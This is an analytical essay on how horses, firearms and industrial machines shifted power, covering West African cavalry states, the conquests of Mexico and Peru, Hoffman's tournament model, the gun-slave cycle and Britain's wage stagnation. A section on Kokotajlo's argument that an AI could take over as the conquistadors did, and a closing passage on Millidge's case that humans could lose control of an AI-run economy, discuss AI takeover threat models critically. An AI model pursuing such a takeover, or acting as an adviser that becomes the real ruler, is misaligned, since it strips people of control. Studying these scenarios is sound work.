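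Disease also limited where horsemen could rule. Tsetse flies, which thrive in damp, shaded country, carry a parasite that kills horses, so cavalry could operate for long only in the drier savanna. The Yoruba kingdom of Oyo, in present-day Nigeria, used horses bought from the north to build an empire in the savanna and extended its power towards the coast through a dry gap in the forest belt. Its cavalry invaded Dahomey several times from 1726, and Dahomey agreed to pay tribute even though Dahomey's soldiers had guns. Kumagai's list of states that horsemen founded includes Benin, but Benin was a forest kingdom where horses were mainly a mark of rank, so conquest by cavalry probably doesn't explain its power.

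Goody argued that these states had a different basis from European feudalism. West African farmers mostly used hoes, and land was plentiful, so a lord gained little by owning fields. Power depended on what Goody called the means of destruction, above all horses and guns. In Gonja, in present-day Ghana, a ruling group that traced its descent to invading horsemen ranked above Muslims and commoners. Because many nobles had their own horses, the king could not easily keep power within his own family, and the kingship rotated among branches of the dynasty. Goody contrasted this with forest kingdoms, where rulers could control imported guns more tightly.

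If Goody is right, horses could sustain domination in the savanna even where land was plentiful, because raiders could enslave people. That qualifies Bowles and Fochesato's account, in which ploughs first make land scarce, and states and slavery then make inequality last. However, there are few reliable figures on inequality among savanna households, so the case is much stronger evidence about domination than about wealth.

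Mounted aristocracies could also lose. In 1804 Muslim reformers in present-day northern Nigeria, who had many archers but few horses, defeated the cavalry of the Hausa kingdom of Gobir. They captured horses, founded the Sokoto Caliphate and raided for slaves on horseback, as the rulers they replaced had done.

### A statistical test of cavalry, states and autocracy

Kumagai's working paper, first released as *Horses, Battles, and the State* (2022) and revised in December 2023, tries to measure the effect of cavalry across the world. Kumagai claimed effects on states and battles in the abstract of the first version, and added autocracy in the revised version. The paper uses the same map of when cavalry spread as several Seshat studies, so it doesn't provide independent evidence on those dates.

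Because strong states can also afford cavalry, Kumagai uses two instrumental variables. The first is distance from Tell el-Ajjul in Gaza, where archaeologists found the oldest known metal bit, from the fifteenth century BCE. The second is an index of how well the climate suits wild horses, set to zero wherever horses did not live in prehistoric times. In simplified form, the two steps are

years of cavalry = b₁ ln(distance) + b₂(horse suitability) + other factors

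outcome = a₁(predicted years of cavalry) + other factors

Within the Old World, cavalry did arrive later in places farther from Tell el-Ajjul. Distance enters Kumagai's equation as a logarithm, so each extra 1% adds six to eight years to the delay, and doubling the distance adds about 420 to 530. Kumagai misreads the equation and states the 1% effect as 601 to 770 years.

The main estimates show what changes when a place has had cavalry for one standard deviation longer, which is roughly 700 to 900 years.

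| Outcome in the Old World | Estimated change |
|---|---|
| Time under a state by 1500 CE, 62 locations | 1,120 years more |
| The same, 108,831 map squares | 573 years more |
| Levels of authority above the local community, 594 societies | 0.4 more |
| Distance to the nearest recorded battle by 900 CE | About two thirds shorter |
| Autocracy score, 1991–2018, 105 countries | 1.4 points higher out of 10 |

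Kumagai estimated when cavalry arrived in most of the map squares from fewer than a hundred dated locations, so the huge number of squares makes the results look more precise than they are. The timing of the effect is better evidence. Longer experience of cavalry is associated with more state history between 500 BCE and 1500 CE, but not before or after. Battles also became more common after cavalry arrived, with no sign of a rise beforehand, though in any half-century 99% of the squares had no recorded battle.

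The method works only if distance from Gaza affected states solely through cavalry. Kumagai shows that this distance was unrelated to population and towns in 2000 BCE, and that it still predicts cavalry after accounting for iron and distance from early farming centres. These checks are useful but don't rule out the effects of later developments. The alphabet, coinage and Islam also spread from the Near East or nearby, and each could have influenced government. It is also unclear why distance should be measured from Tell el-Ajjul. People may have invented the bit somewhere other than where archaeologists found the oldest one, which dates from the age of chariots, centuries before cavalry.

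The suitability index has a different problem in Africa. Kumagai says that horses were not native to the continent, so by the study's formula the index should be zero in both the savanna and the forest. The index therefore can't use the tsetse fly's range to directly compare places where cavalry could survive with places where they could not.

Kumagai's second test uses the return of horses to the Americas. It covers 27 present-day countries from 1000 BCE to 2000 CE, with horse suitability set to zero before 1500 and to its actual value afterwards. A one-standard-deviation rise in horse suitability is associated with a 7.1-point rise in a state development score that averages 8.3. But the test does not control for changes that affected all the countries at once, including European colonisation.

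Suppose, for example, that colonisation raises the state score from 4 to 29 in two countries and that horses have no effect. One country has a suitability of 1 and the other 0.5. Kumagai's method would attribute 30 points to each unit of suitability, because both scores rose when horses became available. If the method allowed for a common change after 1500, the estimate would be zero. Kumagai leaves out this allowance because it would absorb much of the variation in the scores, but the test is meant to explain that variation. The check for earlier differences between countries cannot separate the two effects, because colonisation and horses arrived together.

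The Plains also fit this result poorly. The Comanche used horses to become powerful without building a state, and they weakened Mexican rule in the north. The high scores after 1500 largely reflect colonial governments and the countries that replaced them.

The comparison of battles in the Americas is more careful because one version accounts for changes across the whole hemisphere. Squares more suitable for horses were 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points more likely to have a recorded battle in a given half-century, when the average likelihood was 0.2%. But European settlers may have preferred the same temperate grasslands as horses, and they were more likely to leave written records of their wars.

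The claim about present-day regimes is the weakest. Kumagai suggests that horse-owning elites built autocratic institutions, which then shaped schooling and public attitudes. The suitability index gave inconsistent results for current regimes, so Kumagai dropped it and used only distance from Gaza, leaving no second instrument to check the first. The estimate also partly compares the Middle East with places farther away, so oil wealth, the legacy of Ottoman and European rule, and recent wars could all contribute to the difference.

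Kumagai also compares people who live in the same country but have different ancestry. Those whose ancestors had cavalry for longer express more tolerance of army rule and of leaders who ignore democracy. The comparison rules out differences between countries of residence as an explanation, but not other things that families inherit, such as religion or experience of discrimination. For the army rule result, a statistical test also rejected the assumption that both instruments were valid.

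## Firearms, overseas conquest and the slave trade

Horses also helped the Spaniards who conquered Mexico and Peru, though they had only a few dozen at the decisive moments. In each case, a few hundred Europeans gained control of an empire of millions within a few years. During the same decades, a small Portuguese force seized several of the most important ports in the Indian Ocean. Firearms did less for the Spaniards than for Europeans in later wars, though popular accounts often credit guns for these conquests.

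### Small forces in Mexico, Peru and the Indian Ocean

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 without permission to undertake a conquest. On his way to the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, he fought the city-state of Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs, and then allied with it. Tenochtitlan stood on an island in a lake and had perhaps 200,000 inhabitants. The emperor Moctezuma let Cortés into the city, and Cortés took him hostage. In mid-1520, an uprising drove the Spaniards out with heavy losses. They recovered in Tlaxcala, gathered more allies and besieged Tenochtitlan, which fell in August 1521.

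Francisco Pizarro reached the Inka highlands in 1532, just after Atahualpa defeated his brother in a civil war. Atahualpa agreed to meet Pizarro at Cajamarca. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires*, Atahualpa had some 40,000 men nearby and felt he had little to fear. The Spaniards ambushed his escort, captured him, collected an enormous ransom in gold and executed him in 1533. They then took Cuzco with the help of local allies and ruled through puppet emperors. One of these emperors, Manco Inka, rebelled in 1536, and his forces destroyed four columns of Spanish reinforcements but could not retake Cuzco. Inka resistance continued until 1572.

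The Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque wanted to control trade rather than whole countries. He captured Goa in 1510, Malacca in 1511 and Hormuz in 1515. The Portuguese made merchants buy passes and seized ships that sailed without one. They could enforce the passes because their sturdy ships carried heavy cannon, while many local merchant ships had planks sewn together with rope.

| Campaign | Men | Horses | Guns | Vessels |
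|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés's landing, 1519 | About 500 | 13–16 | About 14 small cannon, 13 handguns | 11 ships |
| Siege of Tenochtitlan, 1521 | About 1,000, plus allies | About 86 | 16–18 cannon | 13 boats built for the lake |
| Pizarro at Cajamarca, 1532 | 168 | 62 | About 12 handguns, 4 small cannon | None (inland) |
| Albuquerque at Malacca, 1511 | About 1,200 | Few or none | Ships' cannon | 17 or 18 ships |

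### Steel, disease and allies

Jared Diamond gives the best-known explanation in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997). He attributes Pizarro's victory to steel weapons and armour, horses, guns, ships, writing and centralised government, and argues that European diseases killed far more Native Americans than European soldiers did. He traces these advantages to geography. Eurasia had more plants and animals that people could domesticate, so dense farming societies developed there early and, in his view, caught epidemic diseases from their livestock.

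In *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, the historian Matthew Restall gives more weight to the Spaniards' Black and Indigenous allies, who vastly outnumbered them. At Tenochtitlan, about 1,000 Spaniards fought beside an estimated 80,000 to 200,000 allies, so Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the attacking army. Indigenous people saw the war as a civil war in which the Spaniards had an important but secondary part.

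Restall also doubts that guns mattered much. In a passage reproduced in Far Outliers' *Germs and Steel, Not Guns, Aided Early Conquistadors* (2012), he notes that cannon were few and hard to move without roads, and that powder often became too damp to fire. He considers the long steel sword the Spaniards' most important weapon. *Heroics of social climbing cowboys*, a review in Times Higher Education, agrees about the sword but argues that Restall underestimates mounted lancers, since Indigenous armies had no horses and no effective defence against a charge. The value of cavalry probably depended on terrain. Horsemen could scatter foot soldiers in the open but were much less useful in the mountain passes where Manco Inka's men trapped the Spanish columns, or on the narrow causeways into Tenochtitlan.

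Disease can't explain Cortés's early successes, because smallpox reached central Mexico only in 1520, after he had allied with Tlaxcala and captured Moctezuma. Smallpox did weaken Tenochtitlan before the siege and kill Moctezuma's successor, but it also killed many of Cortés's allies. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the emperor Huayna Capac several years before Pizarro arrived. His death led to the war between his sons, so disease helped create the divisions that Pizarro exploited.

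Portuguese expansion in the Indian Ocean can be roughly compared with the American conquests. The Portuguese took ports there but no inland empire. They brought no unfamiliar epidemic, and their opponents had steel, horses and cannon. The comparison suggests that sixteenth-century guns and ships gave Europeans much more power at sea than on land. It can't show which factor mattered most, because both disease and weapons differed from the American cases and Albuquerque never tried to conquer the interior.

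### Kokotajlo's argument from the conquistadors

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), an essay for the research project AI Impacts, uses these conquests to argue that an AI would not need "god-like technology" to take over the world. In Kokotajlo's account, the conquerors had a tiny share of the world's resources, only moderately better technology, and little knowledge of the places they invaded. They were also divided, and Cortés had to defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him.

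Kokotajlo asks what would have happened if Cortés had trained 500 local warriors, given them all his equipment and left. He doubts the warriors would have conquered Mexico, and concludes that the Spaniards must also have had better strategy and diplomacy, which they had learned from earlier conquests. An AI with a similar advantage might succeed in the same way, even in a war between humans. One group might defeat another with the help of AI advisers, and the advisers might end up as the real rulers.

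Several readers, including Matthew Barnett, replied that disease was the main cause of the American conquests. Kokotajlo answered that even after losing 90% of their people, the empires would have been far stronger on paper than the invaders. An army cut from 100,000 men to 10,000 would still outnumber 500 invaders by twenty to one. Barnett thought that such losses would destroy a society's chain of command and so reduce its power by much more than 90%. But the population took about a century of repeated epidemics to fall that far, so the figure is too high for the campaigns themselves. Other readers thought that Kokotajlo had underestimated the gap in technology, because horses, steel and disciplined infantry would have given almost any large Eurasian army a great advantage.

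Kokotajlo responded to the criticism about disease by limiting his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption". He removed the limit after reading three long histories, but he should probably have kept it. Atahualpa had just won a civil war, and Cortés depended on peoples who already wanted to overthrow the Aztecs.

The role of cunning is also doubtful. According to an article in ICT, a Native American news outlet, Restall considers it a myth that Cortés outwitted the Aztecs. The Aztecs were skilled diplomats, and he attributes their defeat to disease, political rivalries in the Valley of Mexico and Spanish steel. Tlaxcala's leaders had their own reasons for joining the war, so the alliance is not clear evidence that Cortés was unusually persuasive.

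Kokotajlo denies picking only successes and says the conquistadors had few failed attempts, but several failures are well known. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom Cortés had defeated in 1520, landed about 300 men in Florida in 1528, and only four survived. Hernando de Soto led more than 600 men through the south-east of the present-day United States between 1539 and 1543. They conquered nothing, and he and about half of them died. Even Albuquerque, who according to Kokotajlo had completed his plan by 1513, failed to capture Aden that year. The conquests show that a small group can take control of a large society, but in the Americas this happened where many people in that society were willing to fight for the newcomers.

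### Hoffman's tournament model

Gunpowder weapons originated in China, and armies across Eurasia used them skilfully, but by the 1700s Europeans were well ahead. In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, Hoffman (2012) explains their lead by treating war as a tournament in which rulers learn by fighting.

Two rulers compete for a prize worth P, such as territory or glory. Each pays a fixed cost, b, to have armed forces at all, and then chooses how much military effort, z, to make. A unit of effort costs the first ruler c₁ and the second c₂. These costs are lower for rulers who can raise taxes easily. A ruler's chance of winning equals his share of the total effort, so the first ruler can expect to gain

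P × z₁ / (z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

He adds effort until one more unit would cost as much as it brings in, which happens when Pz₂ / (z₁ + z₂)² = c₁. The second ruler does the same, so Pz₁ / (z₁ + z₂)² = c₂. Adding the two equations gives the total effort:

z₁ + z₂ = P / (c₁ + c₂)

Suppose the prize is worth 100, the fixed cost is 5, and each unit of effort costs each ruler 1. Total effort is 50, or 25 each. Each ruler has an even chance of winning and can expect to gain 50 − 25 − 5 = 20, so both are willing to fight. If each unit of effort cost the second ruler 4 instead, total effort would fall to 20, and he would supply only 4 of it. He would spend 16 for a one-in-five chance of winning, and could expect to gain 20 − 16 − 5 = −1. He would be better off staying out, so the stronger ruler would take the prize without a serious war.

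Repeated wars improve technology because rulers and soldiers find out which weapons and tactics work. If each unit of effort has a 1% chance of producing a useful improvement, the evenly matched rulers have about a 39% chance of getting at least one from each war, while an unchallenged ruler gets none. Technology therefore advances fastest where rulers of similar strength often fight over valuable prizes, use gunpowder, and copy one another's improvements.

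Hoffman believes that western Europe met these conditions better than anywhere else. Chinese governments collected relatively little tax, spent less on navies because they concentrated on defence against nomads, and invested inconsistently in gunpowder weapons. A review of his 2015 book *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* describes this explanation of China's stagnation as quite convincing.

The model takes the prize and the costs as given, so it can't explain why Europe remained divided among evenly matched rulers. Hoffman uses political history to explain that. The model also leaves out the people who paid the taxes and died in the wars, and the possibility of rulers making a deal instead of fighting.

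It also leaves out allies and epidemics. A review in H-France notes that Hoffman quickly dismisses disease as an explanation of European conquest, which is reasonable for eighteenth-century India but less so for Mexico and Peru. His statement in Caltech Magazine's *The Power of Gunpowder* (2016) that gunpowder "allows a small number of people to exercise a lot of influence" describes Portuguese cannon at sea better than the dozen handguns at Cajamarca.

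### Guns and the slave trade in West Africa

Europeans conquered little of West Africa before the nineteenth century, partly because malaria and yellow fever killed so many of them. They sold guns there instead. Britain's Royal African Company shipped about 2,600 firearms a year to Africa in the early 1680s. Estimates of Europe's total shipments in the late eighteenth century range from about 200,000 to 400,000 a year. The number of enslaved people whom Europeans bought on the coast rose steeply over the same period.

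Many historians have suspected a cycle in which people used guns to capture others, sold the captives for more guns and raided again. Threatened neighbours then needed guns too, and captives were the main thing European traders would accept for them. The economists Henry Gemery and Jan Hogendorn described this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which every state would have been safer if none had raided, but a state that held back could be raided by its neighbours. Scholars still disagree about how important imported firearms were (Radburn 2021, *The British gunpowder industry and Atlantic slavery, c.1701-1807*).

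Whatley (2017), in *The gun-slave hypothesis and the 18th century British slave trade*, tested the idea with annual customs records and a database of slave voyages for 1699 to 1807. He measured gunpowder instead of guns because it varied less in quality and spoiled quickly in humid climates, so each year's shipments roughly indicate how much people could shoot. Gunpowder shipments and British purchases of captives were correlated at 0.80 on a logarithmic scale.

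Two things that both grow for a century will be correlated even if they have nothing to do with each other. Whatley therefore estimated the usual long-run relationship between gunpowder, captives and other trade goods, and looked at what happened after years with more gunpowder than usual. In simplified form,

change in captives(t) = α × excess gunpowder(t − 1) + effects of earlier changes + error

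A positive α means that extra gunpowder tended to come before extra captives. Whatley's first estimate of α was 0.12, but it could easily have been chance (p = 0.204). Some British gunpowder helped to capture people whom French or Portuguese traders bought, which would hide part of the effect. When he gave more weight to gunpowder in years when British traders dominated their main ports, α rose to 0.15 (p = 0.053). At that value, 10% more gunpowder than usual went with roughly 1.5% more captives the following year.

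After slave exports rose, gunpowder shipments kept growing for another two or three years, and Whatley concludes that each increased the other. He writes that 1% more gunpowder raised slave exports by 50% on average over five years, but he almost certainly meant about 0.5%. At the rate he states, a 10% increase in gunpowder would have multiplied slave exports more than fiftyfold.

Whatley repeated the test with 17 other categories of goods to check whether the pattern was specific to gunpowder. Wrought iron gave a similar result, possibly because that category included guns. But glass, miscellaneous manufactures and one group of textiles also predicted more captives, when chance alone should have produced about one false positive. Large shipments of many kinds of goods may therefore have been a sign that trade was about to grow.

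His other check used spare capacity in the British gunpowder industry as an instrumental variable. When a war ended, the government bought less gunpowder, so manufacturers could supply Africa cheaply. The check supported his main result, but peace also made Atlantic voyages safer, which alone could have increased the slave trade. The findings also changed between drafts. *The Gun-Slave Cycle in the 18th Century British Slave Trade* (Whatley 2014) finds the cycle in the first half of the century.

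Critics think guns mostly followed wars and slave exports rather than causing them. The historian John Thornton argues that African rulers wanted more guns because they were building larger armies for reasons of their own. Philip Curtin thought many captives were a by-product of wars fought for political reasons. Osei Bonsu, king of Asante in present-day Ghana, told a British envoy that he did not make war to catch slaves "like a thief", though he had good reason to present his wars as honourable. Guns were also useful for defence, especially behind walls, and armies that had them sometimes lost, as Dahomey's did to Oyo's cavalry.

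Whatley's results give the critics some support, because his evidence that gunpowder followed slave exports is statistically stronger than his evidence that it preceded them. But a war with political causes could contribute to the cycle if the winners sold their prisoners for gunpowder. National totals can't show how often that happened. Historians would need records from particular ports and kingdoms to find out whether raids increased after guns arrived.

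### Copying and resisting European weapons

Europe's military lead was widest long after Cortés. By one widely quoted estimate, Europeans controlled about 35% of the world's land in 1800 and 84% in 1914. In the later nineteenth century they had steamships, quinine against malaria, quick-firing rifles and machine guns. At Omdurman in Sudan in 1898, a British-led army killed more than 10,000 enemy soldiers and lost about 50 men.

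Some peoples held out without matching European industry. The Mapuche of southern Chile adopted horses from the Spanish, killed their governor in 1553 and destroyed their towns south of the Biobío river after 1598. The Mapuche stayed largely independent until the Chilean army defeated them in the 1880s.

Portuguese traders brought handguns to Japan in 1543, and local smiths were soon making them in large numbers. Warlords used them in civil wars that left the Tokugawa family in control of the country. Over the next two centuries of peace, Japanese gunmaking improved little, as Hoffman's model would predict for a ruler without serious rivals. When American warships arrived in 1853, Japan was far behind in military technology. Its governments then bought foreign weapons, hired foreign instructors and built their own arsenals and shipyards. In 1905 Japan defeated Russia, and five years later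 it annexed Korea.

Ethiopia relied mainly on imported firearms. Emperor Menelik II bought or received rifles from several European powers, including Italy, which later tried to make his country a protectorate. At Adwa in 1896, his army of about 100,000, most of them with firearms, defeated an Italian force of around 17,000. Italy then recognised Ethiopia's independence. But Ethiopia had little industry and could not keep up as weapons changed. In October 1935 Italy invaded again, this time with aircraft and mustard gas. It took the capital within seven months and held it until 1941.

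## Machines and factories in industrial Britain

Industrial economies produced the steamships and machine guns of the later nineteenth century, and Britain was the first country to industrialise. From the 1760s, British manufacturers mechanised cotton spinning, then weaving, and slowly adopted steam engines in other trades. Employers, clerks and parliamentary committees recorded wages, prices and output, so historians can follow the gains decade by decade, which they can't do for the plough or the war horse.

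### Engels' pause

Friedrich Engels wrote in 1845 that English industrialists were growing rich on the misery of wage earners. Robert Allen argued in *Engels’ pause* (2009) that Engels was largely right about the decades before he wrote. By Allen's figures, output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for the cost of living) rose by only 12%. Over the same period, capital's share of national income roughly doubled, from 20% to 40%, and so did the rate of profit, from about 10% to 20%. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%.

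Allen's explanation is that the new technology made capital scarce. Factories needed machines, and their workers needed houses, streets and drains. Employers could seldom make up for missing capital by hiring more people. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which Allen puts at about 0.2 for 1810. At that value, if labour became 10% dearer relative to capital, employers would use only about 2% more capital per worker. In a simplified version of his model,

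capital's share / labour's share = c × k^(1 − 1/σ)

where c is a constant and k is capital per unit of effective labour, meaning the number of workers multiplied by their productivity. When σ is 0.2, the exponent is −4. Suppose capital earns 25% of national income, labour 60% and land 15%. If productivity runs ahead of investment so that k falls by 10%, and land's share stays the same, capital's share rises to about 33% and labour's falls to 52%.

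The extra profits then paid for the missing capital. Family budgets suggest that workers on average saved nothing, so Allen assumes that all saving came from owners:

investment / national income = 0.138 × (land's share) + 0.196 × (capital's share)

This gives 7.6% of national income with Allen's shares for 1800 and 9.3% with his shares for 1840. By the middle of the century, capital had caught up with productivity, and wages began to rise with output. Allen concludes that wages could not have kept pace earlier, because owners would not save enough until income had shifted towards them.

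His model reproduces the pause well, although he fitted it only to the income shares of 1770 and 1860. It does so without including bad harvests or war, but that doesn't show they had no effect. The model also depends on capital's share of income having risen at labour's expense, which later research disputes.

### How long the pause lasted

In *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2020) rechecked Allen's comparison of growth in output per worker and real wages. He found that Allen's method gives 39% for output per worker, not 46%, and that Allen's own price index gives 18% for real wages.

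| Measure | Growth, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen | 46% |
| Output per worker, Crafts's correction | 39% |
| Output per worker, newer national accounts | 38% |
| Real wages, Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, Allen's price index | 18% |
| Real wages, Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Clark | 47% |

Gregory Clark's figures show no overall gap. Allen rejects Clark's price index and says that even in Clark's earlier figures, wages stopped rising for a while. In *Unreal Wages?*, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of men on annual contracts, because nobody knows how many days a year day labourers worked. They think older studies underestimate how many days a year people worked during industrialisation. If they are right, some of the growth in income came from extra days of work, and daily pay rose less than annual income.

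Crafts's main objection is that workers' living standards can stagnate without employers taking a larger share of income, if the goods workers make fall in price and the food they buy does not. Suppose a worker earns ten shillings a week, which buys one basket of food, and his employer sells cloth at a shilling a yard. If cloth falls to eightpence (two thirds of a shilling) and food stays the same, the employer must sell 15 yards instead of ten to pay the wage, but the wage still buys one basket. Crafts found that wages measured against the prices of what Britain produced roughly kept up with output per worker, so labour's share of income did not fall.

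| Labour's share of national income | About 1800 | 1840s | 1860s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allen (2009) | 55.8% | 49.0% | 44.4% |
| Crafts | 55.8% | 59.2% | 60.2% |
| Clark | 57.7% | 64.5% | 65.1% |
| Allen (2019) | 56.6% | 56.6% | 55.1% |

The last row damages the original argument, because Allen himself later found an almost constant share when he used contemporaries' tables of social classes and their incomes. It is therefore fairly certain that workers' purchasing power grew slowly, but much less certain that capitalists took the difference. Some of the gains went to foreigners who bought British cotton cloth at falling prices.

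Rapid population growth offers another explanation. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2021), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, estimate how wages respond when more people work the same land:

ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − α ln(population)

If α were 0.5, and productivity rose by 5% in a decade while population rose by 12%, wages would fall by nearly 1%. Britain's population grew by about 12% a decade between 1770 and 1820. Allen's model partly supports this explanation, since the pause in wage growth disappears when he removes population growth. But he objects that population grew as fast after 1860, when wages were rising. Bouscasse and colleagues could answer that land mattered much less to production by then, which would make α smaller. However, they use Clark's wage data, so the pause they explain falls mainly in the eighteenth century.

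### The handloom weavers

National averages can hide a disaster in one trade. *Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) describes what happened to handloom cotton weavers, who mostly worked at home. In the early 1700s, spinning 100 pounds of cotton took more than 50,000 hours of work. By about 1795, machines had cut this to 300 hours. Cheap yarn greatly increased demand for weavers, whose numbers rose from 37,000 in 1780 to 240,000 in 1820. In their best years, weavers reportedly earned 40 shillings for a four-day week.

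Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, argues that hand-loom weavers' high pay helped to destroy their trade. It made saving labour more valuable, so even a fairly crude power loom was worth developing. By the mid-1820s, a boy minding two improved power looms could produce up to fifteen times as much as a weaver at home.

| Date | Handloom weavers | Weekly pay | Power looms |
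|---|---|---|---|
| 1806 | 184,000 | 240 pence | Almost none |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 99 pence | 14,150 |
| About 1830–33 | 200,000–250,000 | 75 pence | At least 100,000 |

Handloom weavers' pay fell by 59% between 1806 and 1820, when power looms were still few, while the number of handloom weavers grew by 30%. Weaving was easy to learn and needed little money to start, so newcomers probably drove down pay before machines did. Disrupted trade during the Napoleonic Wars and the return of soldiers in 1815 would have made this worse. Allen, who calculated incomes partly from cloth and yarn prices, instead dates the collapse mainly to the 1820s, which fits the power loom better. The effect of machines after 1820 is clear on either account. Power looms' share of cotton cloth production rose from about 5% in 1815 to 95% in 1845, and only 43,000 handloom weavers were left by 1850.

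Factories offered weavers little escape at first. In 1820 they employed about 11,000 weavers, many of them women and children, who were paid less than skilled men. Average pay across the cotton industry fell from 200 pence a week in 1806 to 108 in 1820, even as the industry boomed. Some weavers refused factory work even when it paid better. The historian E. P. Thompson argued that weavers who entered a mill gave up control of their hours and a family life built around the loom.

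In 1808 Parliament refused weavers' request for a minimum wage. It had already banned workers from organizing to raise their pay, while factory owners informally agreed not to hire people who had left another local employer. In 1812 a crowd burned a power-loom mill at Westhoughton in Lancashire, and the authorities hanged four people for it. In August 1819, cavalry in Manchester charged a crowd of perhaps 60,000 calling for political reform and killed at least 15. In 1826 Lancashire crowds smashed more than 1,000 power looms in a few days, and soldiers shot several people dead.

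### Ricardo's change of mind

The economist David Ricardo told the House of Commons in 1819 that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later, he added a chapter to his *Principles of Political Economy* withdrawing that opinion. Acemoglu and Johnson think the weavers' distress probably changed his mind, though no document proves it.

They explain his worry by distinguishing average from marginal productivity. Suppose ten weavers make 100 pieces of cloth a week, and an eleventh would add nine. With power looms, five attendants make 150 pieces, and a sixth would add two. Output per worker has tripled, but the employer has less reason to hire another worker. Workers can still gain if cheaper goods increase demand for work still done by hand, as happened when machines took over spinning. They gained less from the power loom because machines already did most of the spinning,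 the job closest to weaving. New kinds of work can also raise wages if workers have enough bargaining power to claim a share of the gains.

Acemoglu and Johnson, who also wrote the book *Power and Progress*, apply this to AI. They expect workers to gain little if companies use AI mainly to automate existing jobs and monitor staff, and to gain more if AI gives people better information and new tasks. They see how AI is used as a choice that depends partly on who has power.

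Crafts thinks industrial Britain is a poor precedent for AI because its productivity grew slowly. He estimates that steam power added about 0.02 percentage points a year to the growth of output per worker between 1800 and 1830. But the slow average growth makes the weavers' case more worrying in one respect, because severe losses can be hard to see in averages. The weavers were only about 4% of the workforce in 1820, so the incomes of several hundred thousand people could collapse with little effect on national figures such as the labour share.

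### Children, cities and health

Real wages also don't measure health or the kind of work people did. Acemoglu and Johnson cite research by Humphries that found a surge in child labour among people born between 1791 and 1850, especially in factories and mines. Children had long worked on farms, and weavers' children wound bobbins at home, but in mills they worked under an overseer for twelve hours or more a day, often tying broken threads or cleaning under moving machines.

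The deadliest conditions were in the towns, whether or not they had many factories. According to the statistician William Farr, a newborn in 1841 could expect to live about 45 years in Surrey, 37 in London and 26 in Liverpool. Crowding and sewage explain Liverpool's death rate better than factory work does, since the city was a port with few large mills. In one part of Manchester, 7,095 people shared 33 privies. Machines contributed indirectly to this crowding, since jobs in cotton helped Manchester's population quadruple between 1801 and 1851.

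Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the largest provincial cities fell from 35 years in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s. Romola Davenport has since shown that deaths among small children also rose in many non-industrial places, including some rural ones. She links the rise to a more dangerous form of scarlet fever, which would have struck even without factories.

Height reflects food and disease in childhood. Roderick Floud and colleagues found from military records that men born around 1850 were shorter than men born in the 1820s. But the army relied on volunteers, and if taller men found better jobs elsewhere, recruits could have become shorter even if the population didn't. In 1833, investigators tested the effects of factory work more directly by measuring Sunday-school pupils in Manchester and Stockport. Boys who worked in mills were only slightly shorter than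 those who didn't. Both groups lived in the same unhealthy towns, and the weakest children may already have left the mills, so the comparison can't rule out serious harm.

Food was also expensive for reasons unrelated to machines. Bad harvests and war raised grain prices around 1800, and the Corn Laws, which restricted imports, kept bread expensive between 1815 and 1846. These prices hurt farm labourers as well as mill workers, so the power loom can't explain them, though it can explain why weavers became poorer than other workers.

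### What ended the pause

Most historians agree that real wages were growing steadily by the 1840s. Several reforms that people now associate with workers' gains came later.

| Change | Main dates | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| The vote | 1832, 1867, 1884 | Rose from under 10% of men to about 60% |
| Factory and mine laws | 1833, 1842, 1847 | Limited the hours and ages of child workers, then women's hours |
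| Trade unions | 1824, 1871, 1875 | Became legal, then gained protection for their funds and for strikes |
| Public health | 1848, 1875 | Towns gained powers, then duties, to provide drains and clean water |
| Schooling | 1870, 1880 | Elementary schools spread, then became compulsory |

The 1832 reform enfranchised few workers, and unions still had only about 750,000 members in 1888, so neither can easily explain why wages began to rise around 1840. Allen finds little increase in schooling during the pause, so it also came too late to explain the rise. He attributes most of the rise to accumulated capital and only a small part to emigration and the cheap American grain that arrived after 1870.

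Acemoglu and Johnson put more weight on new tasks. Railways needed drivers, signalmen, clerks and repair workers from the 1830s, and new jobs in engineering and offices became widespread after 1850. This growth seems to have begun earlier, since in Crafts's figures the share of families that were lower-middle-class, such as those of clerks and shopkeepers, rose from 8.6% in 1798 to 15.4% in 1846. New work was therefore appearing during the pause, although a displaced weaver had little chance of becoming a clerk. In Acemoglu and Johnson's account, votes and unions then helped workers keep a share of the gains. The dates fit this account better than the idea that votes and unions started wage growth.

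Politics probably mattered more for health and working conditions. Clark Nardinelli argued that new machinery and rising family incomes were already reducing child labour in textile mills before the law of 1833. But that law created inspectors, and later laws covered mines and shortened the working day. Historians disagree more sharply about mortality. Thomas McKeown credited better food for most of the decline in deaths, while Szreter credited town councils that spent heavily on water and sewers, especially from the 1870s. Jonathan Chapman estimated that this spending accounted for about 30%, and possibly more, of the fall in urban mortality between 1861 and 1900. Private employers had little reason to build sewers for a whole town, so higher wages alone would not have produced them.

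### What happened to the landed aristocracy

The Industrial Revolution also changed the main source of wealth, which put the existing elite's position at risk. In 2024, the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that the landed aristocracy began the period with most of the capital and control of politics, yet became a minor force within 100 to 200 years, often without violence. He used this case to dispute the idea that humans would stay in charge of an AI-run economy simply because they owned its capital.

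In his account, factories and railways earned more than farmland and could multiply in a way that land could not. Many founders started with a small loan and reinvested their profits, so landowners had no easy way to buy a share of every promising firm. Landlords also knew what a farm could pay in rent but not what a factory site was worth to its owner, who therefore kept much of the gain. Millidge adds that even a small leak of wealth to newcomers eventually dilutes the original owners. If a fraction q leaks in each round of growth, their share after n rounds is

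(1 − q)^n

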